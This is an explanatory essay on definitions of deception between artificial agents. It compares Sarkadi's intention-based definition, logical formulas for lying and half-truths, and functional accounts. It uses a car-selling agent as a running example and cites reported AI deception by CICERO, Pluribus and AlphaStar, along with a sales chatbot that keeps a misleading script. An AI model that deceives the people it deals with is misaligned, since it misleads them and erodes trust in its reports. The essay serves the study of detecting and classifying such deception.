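# Defining deception between artificial agents: intention, a target, and a model of the target's mind

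## What the definition says and the ideas it rests on

Deception between artificial agents is a research topic in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that act on their own and interact with one another. Researchers there use a working definition that requires the deceiver to intend to deceive, to have a target it wants to mislead, and to have a model of that target's mind. The definition comes mainly from the computer scientist Ştefan Sarkadi and colleagues, who have published several wordings of it since 2018, drawing on philosophy, communication theory and logic.

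A small case in Sarkadi's *Deception* (2018) meets all three requirements. The deceiver wants the target to believe q. It knows that p is false and that the target accepts the rule "if p then q", so it tells the target p. The target believes p, applies the rule and concludes q. Suppose that the deceiver is an agent selling a used car, that p is "the car passed its inspection" and that q is "the car is safe". The seller knows that the car failed and that the buyer treats a passed inspection as proof of safety, and it says that the car passed. The buyer then infers that the car is safe, though nobody has told it so.

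The seller says p with the intention that the buyer, its target, will conclude q. A seller who had misread the inspection report might say the same sentence and cause the same belief, but would only be mistaken. The seller also has a very small model of the buyer's mind, since it knows that the buyer accepts the rule. Without that knowledge, it would have no reason to expect a remark about an inspection to produce any belief about safety.

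For q to be the false belief, the seller must also think that the car is unsafe, which does not follow from the failed inspection (the car might have failed over a broken number-plate light). Sarkadi (2018) does not state this condition. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller version, in which the deceiver explicitly disbelieves the conclusion as well as the premise.

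### Beliefs, desires, intentions and other minds

In this literature, a belief is whatever an agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. A desire is a state of affairs the agent wants. An intention is a desire the agent has committed to and acts on. A seller may want both to sell a car today and to keep a good reputation. If it settles on a plan for the sale and starts to carry it out, it intends the sale, while keeping a good reputation remains only a desire.

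A BDI agent is a program built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It stores its beliefs, updates them as messages arrive, and picks actions that it expects to serve its desires. None of this requires consciousness. In Jason, the agent programming language that Sarkadi and colleagues used in 2019, the belief that a certain car is safe is a line of code tagged with its source, the seller.

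Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Psychologists track how it develops in children with false-belief tests, which check whether a child grasps that somebody else can believe a thing the child knows to be untrue. In a BDI agent it takes the form of beliefs about beliefs. Write B for belief and D for desire, with a subscript for the owner, s for the seller and b for the buyer. Before it speaks, the seller is in this state:

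- $B_s(\neg p)$ and $B_s(\neg q)$: it believes that the car failed the inspection and that the car is unsafe.
- $B_s(B_b(p \to q))$: it believes that the buyer believes that a car which passed is safe.
- $D_s(B_b(q))$: it wants the buyer to believe that the car is safe.

The definition also requires a model of the target's mind, meaning beliefs about what the target believes. An agent can store these beliefs in advance and derive new ones by simulation, working out what the target would come to believe after a given message. The definitions in the 2019 paper have a symbol for such beliefs but none for intention, which is one reason intention is the hardest of the three requirements to write down.

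### Four wordings

The idea of machines that deceive on purpose long predates this definition. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, one player tries to get an interrogator to make a wrong identification. Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted in *Artificial liars* (2000) that artificial agents would deliberately deceive their users and one another, sometimes from malice and sometimes in the user's interest.

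The 2019 definition of deception is one agent's intention to make another believe something that the first believes to be false, "with the aim of achieving an ulterior goal or desire". Sarkadi worded the definition differently in 2018, repeated the 2019 version almost unchanged in a chapter of Castagna, Mosca and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), and changed it again in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

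| Source | What deception is | Name for the target | Content of the false belief | Ulterior goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkadi, 2018 | "the intended action (or actions)" of the deceiver | Interrogator | Something true that the deceiver thinks false, or the reverse | Absent from the definition |
| Sarkadi and colleagues, 2019 | An intention to "make" the target believe | Interrogator | Something true that the deceiver thinks false | Present |
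| Castagna and colleagues, 2020 | An intention to "make or cause" the target to believe | Target agent | Something true that the deceiver thinks false | Present |
| Sarkadi, 2024 | An "intentional process" | Target | Something true that the deceiver thinks false, or the reverse | Present |

The second column matters most. Read literally, the 2019 wording covers an agent that has formed its intention but not yet acted, while the 2018 wording requires an act. "Intentional process" seems to cover both planning and execution, which suits a modeller better, since a program's log will contain a series of steps and seldom a single moment of intending. The difference in the fourth column is smaller than it looks. Making someone believe that p is false means making them believe that not-p is true, so in ordinary logic the shorter wording already covers both directions.

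The ulterior goal is the further goal that the false belief serves, such as selling the car. As a fourth requirement, it would exclude almost nothing, because Sarkadi's 2020 chapter allows the goal to be simply that the target holds the false belief. When there is a further goal, causing the belief becomes a subgoal.

Sarkadi (2024) also gives a reason for keeping the definition short. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan had listed the ways to deceive, from planting a new false belief to letting someone lose a true one. Following the communication researcher Timothy Levine, Sarkadi objects that such a list classifies behaviour without defining deception, and he adopts what he calls a functional definition instead. An earlier paper, *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), uses a much looser description that does not mention false belief: deception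 is a strategic social behaviour by which agents gain an advantage over those they interact with.

### Where the model of the mind comes in

The definition's wording includes intention and a target, but none of its four versions mentions a model of the target's mind. Sarkadi and colleagues add this model in 2019 as a precondition for any deceptive interaction, and present it as following from their definitions. They argue that a deceiver cannot know what the target will infer from a message unless it knows what the target already believes and can reason about those beliefs as the target would. Suppose an agent without that knowledge happens to say p, and the target concludes q. From outside, this looks just like the car sale, but Sarkadi and colleagues don't call it deception because the agent did no deceptive reasoning and may as well have spoken at random.

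The precondition follows from the definition only with the further premise that an agent cannot intend a result without representing how its action would bring that result about. This premise is hard to deny for agents that plan, as the ones in the 2019 paper do. It is less obvious for an agent that repeats a trick because the trick worked last time. Anyone who thinks such an agent can still intend to mislead will keep the first two requirements and drop the third.

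Sarkadi also draws on psychology and earlier work on machine deception to support the theory-of-mind requirement. The 2018 paper, citing Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, calls theory of mind a "necessary requirement" for artificial agents to deceive and to detect deception. By 2024, Sarkadi finds that three leading psychological theories of deception rely on theory of mind, explicitly or implicitly, and agrees with Levine that deception is a special case of using it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues, including Sarkadi, hold that agents can create false beliefs and conceal their true intentions by taking another's perspective. This is a weaker claim, since it makes theory of mind one means of deception but not necessarily the only one.

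### Deceiving without lying

Sarkadi (2018) defines lying as saying that something is true when it is false, or the reverse, and uses two cases to show how deceiving differs. In one, a person who hates tea wants a friend to think otherwise, and so drinks tea in front of the friend every day. The friend rationally concludes that the person likes tea. The person has deceived the friend without lying, because they never said anything about liking tea. Sarkadi uses the case mainly to show that the most likely explanation of accurate observations can be wrong. This is why he studies deception with BDI agents, whose intentions a researcher can look up, and distrusts methods that work from behaviour alone.

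The other case concerns an agent with a reputation for lying, whose target believes the opposite of whatever the agent says. The agent can mislead this target by telling the truth. If the car buyer distrusts the seller in this way, the seller can deceive the buyer by admitting that the car failed its inspection, because the buyer will infer that it passed and is safe. Whether a statement deceives depends on what the buyer believes, so a seller with the wrong model of the buyer will choose the wrong statement.

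Philosophers call this manoeuvre a double bluff. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon illustrates it with a joke about a traveller who truthfully says he is going to Pinsk so that his companion will think he is going to Minsk. Mahon does not count this as lying. On the traditional definition he sets out, lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it to be true.

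Mahon's definition of lying is better than the one in Sarkadi's paper, which would count anyone who is honestly wrong as a liar. It also casts doubt on Sarkadi's claim that deceiving requires a theory of mind and lying does not. Mahon's liar wants the hearer to accept something the liar believes is false, which is the same intention that makes an agent a deceiver in the 2019 definition. If that intention requires a model of the other's mind, then this kind of lying does too. Sarkadi's contrast holds only if a lie is just a false sentence, regardless of the effect the speaker intends.

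### Attempt and success

Under the 2019 wording, an attempt to mislead counts as deception even if it fails, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Sarkadi and colleagues therefore define success separately. Deception succeeds when the target's final conclusion is a belief that the deceiver wanted it to reach and believes to be false. If the buyer checks the inspection records and decides not to buy, the seller's deception has failed.

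This test concerns only what the target ends up believing. A target can form the false belief the deceiver wanted even though the deceiver made no attempt to cause it, which Sarkadi and colleagues call unintended deception. This passes the test for success but is not deception by their own definition, so judging whether an agent deceived requires checking the attempt as well as the result. In the 2020 chapter, deception is successful once the deceiver achieves its ulterior goal. If a seller who wants a sale convinces a buyer that the car is safe, but the buyer then decides to take the train, the deception succeeds by the 2019 test and fails by the 2020 one.

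The standard philosophical definition, which Mahon also gives, is stricter. Under it, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A failed attempt does not count, nor does causing a belief that the deceiver wrongly thinks is false. Mahon discusses a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks this is false and wants them to believe it, but the comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Mahon concludes that Ibbieta lied to the guards but did not deceive them about where the man was, since what they came to believe was true. By the 2019 test, Ibbieta did succeed in deceiving them, because only the deceiver's own view of the belief matters.

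Which is better depends on the purpose. Explaining why an agent chose its message requires knowing only what the agent believed, but measuring the harm to the target also requires knowing whether the target ended up with a false belief. This is easy to check in a simulation, because the modeller knows the true state of the world.

Sarkadi's wording also suits work on machines better than the traditional definition of lying, which requires the addressee to be a person. Mahon explains that under the traditional definition one cannot lie to something one believes to be a goldfish, a dog or a robot. Sarkadi writes of agents throughout, so a program can be either the deceiver or the target.

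Anyone who builds a deceptive agent, or accuses an agent of deception, has to answer three questions. What in the agent makes it true that it acted to produce the false belief, rather than by accident or mistake? Which agent did it intend to mislead, and about exactly which proposition? What did it represent about the target's mind that gave it reason to expect the false belief to follow?

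## How to specify the intention to deceive

A modeller can put an intention to deceive into a symbolic model in two main ways. One is to add an operator for intention and define rules for it. The other is to give the agent a desire about the target's belief and a planner that looks for an act to satisfy it. The operator is better for proving things about deception, while the planner is better for building a deceiver and checking afterwards what it was trying to do.

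### Intention as an operator

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic with operators for belief (B), intention (I) and communication (C). Take the car seller s, who tells the buyer b that the car passed its inspection (p). The seller lies if

$$C_{sb}(p) \wedge B_s(\neg p) \wedge I_s(B_b(p))$$

The first term means that the seller communicates p to the buyer, in words or otherwise. The second means that the seller believes p is false, though p may be true. The third means that the seller intends the buyer to believe p, which keeps jokes and metaphors from counting as lies.

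An honest seller also intends the buyer to believe p, so the third term is an intention to deceive only when combined with the seller's disbelief. Sakama and colleagues prove that a speaker who communicates p and intends the hearer to believe it falls into exactly one of three classes. The speaker is sincere if it believes p and lying if it believes not-p. If it has no belief either way, it is engaged in "intentional bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

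The intention can also concern something other than the sentence spoken. In the car sale, the seller says p so that the buyer will conclude q, that the car is safe. Sakama and colleagues call this a lie with an objective:

$$I_s(B_b(q)) \wedge \neg B_s(B_b(q)) \wedge B_s(B_b(p \to q)) \wedge B_s(\neg p) \wedge C_{sb}(p)$$

The seller disbelieves p but says it, intending the buyer to believe q, that the car is safe. The seller thinks the buyer accepts "if p then q" and does not think the buyer already believes q. Like Sarkadi's 2018 case, the formula does not require the seller to disbelieve q, so the modeller has to add $B_s(\neg q)$, the seller's belief that q is false, to specify deception about the car's safety.

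Their formula for a half-truth does include such a term. For example, John truthfully tells Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping she will conclude that his income is stable. He doesn't believe that conclusion himself, because he knows his employer is nearly bankrupt.

In this framework, lying depends only on the speaker, while deception also requires an effect on the hearer. A speaker deceives by lying when the lie causes the hearer to believe p, written $LIE_{sb}(p) \Rightarrow B_b(p)$. The arrow stands for causation and holds only if both sides are true. A lie that the buyer sees through is therefore only an attempt at deception. Similar formulas cover half-truths, withheld information and intentional bullshit.

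The causal arrow repairs an earlier definition by Barry O'Neill, under which a deceives b if a disbelieves p, intends b to believe p, and b does believe p. A seller who stays at home hoping that a buyer will overrate a car would satisfy that definition if the buyer happened to overrate it. The repaired definition still does not require p to be false, so it would count Sartre's prisoner as having deceived his guards. The same three researchers have also changed how they use the word "deception". *A logical account of lying* (2010) treated deception as a weak form of dishonesty, close to what they now call a half-truth.

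The intention operator's rules make an agent intend whatever follows from what it intends, if the connection holds in every possible world of the model. Suppose a model includes a law that a buyer who thinks this car is safe stops looking elsewhere, so that the dealer next door loses a customer. A seller who intends the buyer to think the car is safe then also intends the neighbour's loss, even if the seller has never thought about the neighbour. Under another axiom, an agent that does not communicate something intends not to communicate it, so all silence is intentional. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, add that logics of this kind are static and cannot model how a lie changes beliefs.

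More important for anyone judging a real program, the intention operator provides no way to find out whether an agent intends anything. The modeller stipulates the intention. That is fine for a proof, but someone accusing a program of deception needs some fact about the program that makes the stipulation true.

### Intention as a desire with a planner

In a BDI agent, the modeller can specify the desire that the buyer believe q, written $D_s(B_b(q))$, and let the planner choose the message. The planner uses the stored model of the buyer to predict what the buyer would believe after each available message, then picks one that should lead the buyer to believe q. The agent's intention is the goal it has adopted together with the plan it is carrying out, and a researcher can read both in the program's log.

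The desire alone would not be enough. Suppose the seller knows the brakes are bad and wants the buyer to think the car is safe, but has resolved to answer questions honestly. When asked about the inspection, the seller misreads the report and says the car passed, so the buyer concludes that the car is safe. The statement produced the false belief the seller wanted, but that desire played no part in the seller's choice of words, so the seller did not make the statement in order to mislead.

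The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work underlies the BDI architecture, held that an intention commits an agent in a way that a desire does not. An agent can have conflicting desires, but its intentions have to be consistent with each other. Once it intends something, it looks for a way to achieve it and does not reconsider without a reason. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized a version of this in logic in 1990. Their agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that its reason for pursuing the goal no longer holds.

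This affects what a deceiver does. If the inspection result doesn't persuade the buyer, a seller who intends the buyer to think the car is safe will try something else, perhaps pointing to the new tyres, and will avoid mentioning the brakes, while a seller who merely wishes the buyer thought so may do neither. The operator of Sakama and colleagues misses part of this because it covers only the intention to do something now. Under their definition, a seller who plans on Thursday to mislead a customer on Saturday does not yet intend to deceive.

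A modeller can combine both methods by using the log to determine when the operator applies. $I_s(B_b(q))$ would be true when the log shows that the seller adopted the goal of making the buyer believe q and chose its current act to achieve it. The modeller can then still use the formulas to classify the act, and a researcher can check the intention term against the log.

### A test for aims and side effects

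A planner may predict many effects of one message. The seller's remark might convince the buyer, please the seller's employer and give a bystander too high an opinion of the brand. To find out whether a particular false belief was an aim or a foreseen side effect, we can ask whether the agent would still choose the act if it no longer produced that belief.

In a symbolic model, we can test whether an agent intended to cause a false belief by changing its prediction so that it no longer expects the belief to follow, then running the planner again. The change has to be to the prediction because an agent chooses by what it expects. It also has to remove whatever the agent expected to gain through the false belief, such as a sale. If the sale stayed in the prediction, the seller might well say the same thing again, and the test would wrongly indicate that it did not intend to deceive. Effects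 that do not depend on the belief stay as they were. If the planner now picks a different action, the false belief was an aim, either as an end or as a means.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that Ward and colleagues formally define intention by supposing that the outcome is guaranteed and asking whether the agent would then have chosen differently.

The plain test can miss an intention to deceive when the agent has two reasons to say something, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the seller says "it passed" to mislead the buyer, but its employer also insists on the phrase. The seller would say it even if nobody believed it, so the test would classify the buyer's false belief as a side effect. The log is better evidence in this case because it may show that the planner adopted both goals.

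A guest who disliked the soup tells the cook a white lie, that it was delicious. If the guest would have praised the bread instead had the cook been certain to see through the remark, then the guest intended the cook to form a false belief, even though the motive was kind. If the guest would have said "delicious" regardless, because manners require it, then any false belief is a side effect of being polite.

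A poker player who bluffs raises with a weak hand so that the others will think it strong and fold. The player would not raise if doing so did not have this effect on their beliefs. The player intends to deceive even though the rules allow bluffing and everyone at the table expects it.

The seller misreads the inspection report and tells the buyer that the car passed. It may well have spoken only to inform the buyer, and would have kept quiet if the buyer were not going to believe the statement. The test is then positive, but the seller did not intend to deceive, because it believed what it said. The test covers only the purpose of an act, so the modeller has to check separately that the agent thought the resulting belief was false.

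Sakama and colleagues give an example of a statement made with no regard for truth. A financial consultant, paid by the hour, recommends stocks without any idea whether they are a good investment. He does not care whether the client comes to believe in stocks, but he does care that the client thinks the advice rests on expertise, and he almost certainly knows that it does not. Whether he intends to deceive therefore depends on the proposition in question, since he intends to deceive the client about himself but not about stocks.

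A salesman on commission is a harder case to classify. He tells customers that a product is of high quality without knowing whether it is, and he wants them to believe it. Under Sarkadi's definition, this is not deception about quality, because the salesman does not believe his claim is false. Sakama and colleagues count it as deception by bullshitting if the customer is convinced. If a definition requires the deceiver to believe the claim is false, an agent can fall outside it by not checking. A modeller can close this loophole by replacing "believes that p is false" with "does not believe that p".

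### Whether the deceiver needs a further goal

A seller usually misleads buyers to sell cars, but a prankster may only want somebody to believe something false. The test treats the two alike because both would choose differently without the false belief, which is a means to a sale for the seller and the goal itself for the prankster.

Misleading for its own sake should count as deception, and the logic also supports this. When the objective of a lie is the sentence the liar utters, the formula of Sakama and colleagues reduces to an ordinary lie with no further goal, plus the condition that the speaker does not think the hearer already believes the sentence. An ulterior goal is still worth recording because it helps to predict when an agent will deceive and when it will stop.

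A deceiver's goal can be to benefit someone else. Economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy sorted lies by who gains and who loses, and found that a fair number of people will tell a lie that costs them a little and helps someone else a lot. A definition that requires a benefit to the deceiver would exclude these lies.

### Definitions without intention

In *Deception: A Functional Account* (2018), the philosophers Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte start with animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another species, lure its males and eat them. Biologists call this deception, though nobody supposes that a firefly has intentions about what a male believes. A definition that requires intention therefore excludes the firefly, but one that simply drops intention has trouble distinguishing deception from error.

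One answer is to replace intention with function. On this account, a state of an organism is deceptive if its function is to misinform another organism or keep information from it, and it does so. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump blood. Similarly, the false mating flash exists because it misinforms males. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakes something harmless for a predator also misinforms its group, but such calls exist because they are right often enough, so the mistaken call is an error rather than deception.

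Artiga and Paternotte leave open what misinformation is. One measure they discuss, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, gives the information that a message m carries about a state q as

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

A message misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain. Suppose half the cars on a lot are safe, as are 80 per cent of those the seller says passed. If the seller says "it passed" about an unsafe car, the message carries $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.68 bits, in favour of the wrong state. The figure is the same whether the seller lied or misread the report, so distinguishing the two requires a separate condition, which function is meant to provide.

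In people, an intention can give an act its function. Artiga and Paternotte say that Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to. On this view, intentional deception is one kind of deception among others. The view has since gained support. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) began as a defence of the idea that deception is a kind of manipulation, but its author changed approach partly because of their paper.

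Applied to software, the functional account would cover an agent that repeats a trick only because the trick worked. Suppose a dealership tries ten sales scripts on its chatbot and keeps the one that sells the most cars, which it does by misleading buyers about safety. The chatbot has no model of anyone's mind, but the script would still be deceptive, because its misleading effect explains why the dealership still uses it. It would not have been deceptive on its first day, when the dealership had picked it at random. Artiga and Paternotte likewise say it is not deception when a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse a signal, and call this something like a collective error. The account therefore requires an investigator to examine a behaviour's history and show that it persisted because it misled, and not because, say, the script was short.

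Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, drop the history as well. They define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve some result other than truth. The word "systematic" excludes false beliefs that arise by coincidence. They think it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs, desires or goals, and they do not want work on the risks to wait for philosophers to agree. They therefore look at whether a system shows patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. They argue in an appendix that some AI systems may well have beliefs and goals, but their definition does not depend on this.

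Park and colleagues' examples include Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding, and AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game *StarCraft II* that sent troops to one place as a distraction from an attack elsewhere. A definition based on intention would probably also count these as deception if one could establish the intention. The two definitions differ on language models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the training rewards imitating text, not accuracy. A modeller who requires intention would classify it as a mistaken report or as a statement made without regard for truth.

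A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also leaves intention out of its definition, but requires that the false belief lead the receiver to act in a way that benefits the AI system. This definition is narrower than Artiga and Paternotte's, which allows deception that benefits only its target.

### What behaviour can show about intention

The usual reply is that behaviour alone cannot separate deceit from error. In Sarkadi's example, a friend who drinks tea they hate behaves exactly like someone who enjoys it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly argues that a deceiver in an AI experiment must mislead another agent while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and that researchers who cannot establish both should be careful about using the word "deception". According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the definition by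 Park and colleagues is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show that deception explains why a model behaved as it did.

A single act doesn't show whether an agent intended to deceive, but a pattern of behaviour can support that charge without anyone inspecting the agent's program. If an artificial agent selling cars misdescribes one car, nobody can tell from that whether it lied. If it misdescribes thirty cars out of a hundred, always in its own favour, honest misreading looks less likely, though a faulty scanner that reads every "fail" as "pass" would produce the same record. If it also tells the truth whenever the customer is a mechanic, the faulty scanner is no longer a good explanation.

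Park and colleagues rely on such evidence themselves. Their best case is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that England was convinced. They point out that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the betrayal. Their definition does not need this argument about intention, but the argument makes the case more convincing than a count of false beliefs would.

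In *Deceptive AI and Society*, Sarkadi distinguishes intentional from unintentional AI deception. Strictly, "unintentional deception" contradicts a definition that requires intention, so "deception" has to mean the effect on the target in that phrase and the act in "intentional deception". Sarkadi's unintentional deception is also broader than the unintended deception of the 2019 paper, where the agent at least wanted the target to hold the false belief. For some research, only the effect matters. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Sarkadi co-wrote, found that ChatGPT users become more cautious after meeting deceptive information, and a user can react that way whatever caused the information to be wrong.

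The table gives the verdicts on four cases, assuming that the target ends up with a false belief.

| Case | Intention required | Function required | Systematic pattern required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single white lie | Deception | Deception | Not deception unless it belongs to a pattern |
| A single misread report | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| A salesman's claim about a product he knows nothing about | Not deception about the product | Doubtful, since he means to persuade and not to misinform | Deception if he does it regularly to make sales |
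| A script the dealership keeps because it misleads | Not deception by the chatbot | Deception | Deception |

Requiring intention gives the best explanation of a particular act and distinguishes an honest mistake from a lie. But it requires access to the agent's goals, or a good deal of behavioural evidence in their place. It also means that the chatbot is not deceptive even if its script misleads a thousand buyers, though the dealership may be if it knew why the script sold so well. The definition by Park and colleagues immediately classifies the script as deceptive, which is what someone deciding whether to deploy the chatbot needs to know. But it would also classify the faulty scanner as deceptive if the dealership had kept it for the sake of sales, and it does not tell an engineer whether to repair the scanner or change the agent's goals. For a BDI agent with a readable log, there is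 little reason to give up the intention requirement, since the log shows the agent's goal and plan.

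## How to specify the target and the false belief

A full specification of the target includes whom the deceiver wants to mislead, about which proposition, and how it wants the target's belief to change. In the car sale, the target is the buyer and the proposition is q, "the car is safe". The seller wants the buyer to go from having no opinion about q to believing it. "The seller deceives the buyer" leaves out the proposition and the change, so the seller could be making the same remark about the inspection for different purposes. The seller might want to stop a buyer who already trusts the car from hiring a mechanic, or to make a buyer who suspects the brakes less sure that something is wrong with them.

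### Chisholm and Feehan's forms

A buyer can believe a false proposition q, believe that q is false, or believe neither. Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, has eight forms of deception. The target may acquire or keep a false belief, or lose or fail to gain a true one, and the deceiver may either cause or allow each of these four outcomes.

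| What happens to the buyer | The seller causes it | The seller allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief | Says that the car passed its inspection | Watches the buyer read an outdated listing that calls the car safe, and stays silent |
| Keeps a false belief | Talks a buyer who trusts the car out of hiring a mechanic | Does not correct a buyer who remarks on how safe the car is |
| Loses a true belief | Tells a buyer who rightly distrusts the brakes that brake tests are unreliable, so that the buyer no longer knows what to think | Lets the failed test drop out of the buyer's memory when a reminder would have kept it there |
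| Fails to gain a true belief | Deletes the inspection report before the buyer opens it | Lets the buyer leave without mentioning the report |

When a buyer keeps a false belief, a log of the buyer's beliefs will show no change after the seller acts. Chisholm and Feehan's test is whether the buyer would have given up the belief "but for the act" of the seller. In a simulation, the modeller can run the sale again without the act and compare the buyer's beliefs in the two runs. The same comparison works for a buyer who fails to gain a true belief.

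Every wording of the working definition covers a seller that causes a new false belief. "Make the target believe" can also cover sustaining a belief that the target would otherwise drop. It is less clear whether the definition covers allowing a false belief to continue, but a planner can include silence among its options. If the seller compares mentioning the brakes with saying nothing, and says nothing so that the buyer will go on thinking the car is safe, its silence should count as deception. A seller that never considered mentioning the brakes has not deceived anyone by its silence.

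The definition does not cover cases in which the buyer only loses a true belief or fails to gain one, since the buyer ends up with no false belief. Some philosophers think it is right to exclude them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga, and Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. Logicians have treated these cases both as forms of deception and as a separate category. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) translated Chisholm and Feehan's forms into a logic of action and belief, while Sakama and colleagues later gave withholding information its own category. The separate category is more useful to a modeller because hiding a report and lying about it need different remedies.

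Keeping an agent ignorant can sometimes give it a false belief, however. The agents in the 2019 model of Sarkadi and colleagues can use negation as failure, a rule by which an agent concludes that any statement it cannot derive is false. Suppose the buyer applies this rule to "the car failed its inspection". Once the seller has deleted the report, the buyer will conclude that the car did not fail. Deleting the report therefore gives this buyer a false belief, so the working definition applies.

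### What the target knows beforehand

Sarkadi and colleagues require the deceiver to have a model of the target's mind, and they also put two conditions on the target. The "known unknown" condition is that the target knows it lacks some information, as when the buyer knows that it doesn't know whether the car passed. The "unknown unknown" condition is that the target is not yet aware of the belief the deceiver wants it to reach, here that the car is safe.

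They call the known unknown a weak condition because deception can occur without it. The seller can tell a buyer who never thought to ask that the car passed, and the buyer will still conclude that the car is safe. The condition mainly gives the target a reason to ask a question.

The unknown unknown is a strong condition because Sarkadi and colleagues' model cannot handle a target that does not meet it. If the buyer already believes that the car is safe, the seller cannot cause that belief. If the buyer believes that the car is unsafe, it has to choose between its old belief and the new conclusion, and the seller would have to predict that choice. Sarkadi and colleagues leave such cases for later work. The condition therefore limits their model, not deception itself, which often involves maintaining a false belief or talking somebody out of a true one.

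The wording of the strong condition is also too strict. They reason that a target already aware of the conclusion must already have a belief about it, true or false. But a buyer can wonder whether the car is safe without believing either answer, just as it can wonder about the inspection. Their argument needs only the condition that the buyer has no belief about q:

$$\neg B_b(q) \wedge \neg B_b(\neg q)$$

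Their rule for answering a question deceptively has the deceiver check that the target has no belief about p, that it would infer q from p, and that deception is likely enough to succeed, but not whether the target already believes q. A buyer who already thought the car was safe would pass these checks and end up with the false belief the seller wanted, although the seller had not produced it. Anyone who reuses the rule should add a check that the target does not already believe q.

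### Crowds and bystanders

A deceiver does not need to know who its targets are. Mahon notes in the encyclopedia entry that people can lie to a general audience, for example in a magazine advertisement or an email to a mailing list. But the deceiver does need some idea of what the audience will infer. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) describes a marketing machine that never gives false information. It realises that most people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third, and uses this to make an offer look better than a competitor's.

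The target here is defined by a description, "anyone who sees the offer and makes that mistake", which excludes shoppers who can compare fractions. The modeller also has to specify how many people the deceiver wants to mislead. A dealership with one car to sell needs only one reader to believe the car is safe, but a manufacturer hiding a fault may need nearly every reader to believe it.

The target may also be someone the deceiver isn't talking to. In one of Mahon's examples, two people believe the FBI is listening to their phone call, and one tells the other that "the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" to mislead the agents. On the traditional definition of lying, this is not a lie to the agents because the speaker isn't addressing them, but it still deceives them if they believe it.

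Suppose a second customer overhears the car seller and also concludes that the car is safe. This customer is not a target if the seller did not know they were there, or knew but would have spoken whatever they concluded. Many philosophers would say that the seller misled this customer without deceiving them, though Chisholm and Feehan allow for unintentional deception.

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the functional test to people. If somebody's behaviour had the function of misleading, anyone it misleads is not misled by mere accident, even if nobody intended to deceive that person. By this test the second customer may well count as deceived. The test helps establish who has a complaint against the seller, but using it in a specification would make everybody within earshot a target.

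Even the person the speaker addresses may not be a target. Mahon imagines Steffi telling Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She did not want him to believe anything false, so if deception has to be intentional, she did not deceive him.

### Machines as targets

On the traditional definition, the target of deception can be anything that can have beliefs, which Mahon says may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants. Whether a program qualifies depends on what counts as a belief. This is easy to settle for a BDI agent, because a researcher can read its stored beliefs.

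For other programs, one option is to ascribe beliefs from behaviour alone, as *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) does. In its example, a defender knows whether it is strong or weak, but a possible attacker does not. The attacker's best policy is to attack only if the defender retreats, so a weak defender can stay safe by standing its ground. The attacker then does not attack, and on that basis is said to believe falsely that the defender is strong. Because the belief is ascribed from behaviour, the same method applies whether the attacker is a person or a program.

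A program can also pass a false statement to the target without being the target itself. Mahon counts false answers typed into a cash machine as lies told to people through the machine. If the car seller enters a false mileage on a listings site that only displays it, the target is whoever reads the listing. If the site's software uses the mileage to value the car, the seller may be trying to mislead the software as well.

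Software targets raise a further problem because another program may be able to change their beliefs directly. Suppose the seller hacks into the buyer and writes "the car is safe" into its memory. Mahon discusses a similar case, in which Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain. On one view this is not deception, because Ben's belief is not based on evidence that Andrew provided. Modellers should adopt this evidence condition, since checking messages can protect a buyer from false ones but not from a seller who can edit its memory.

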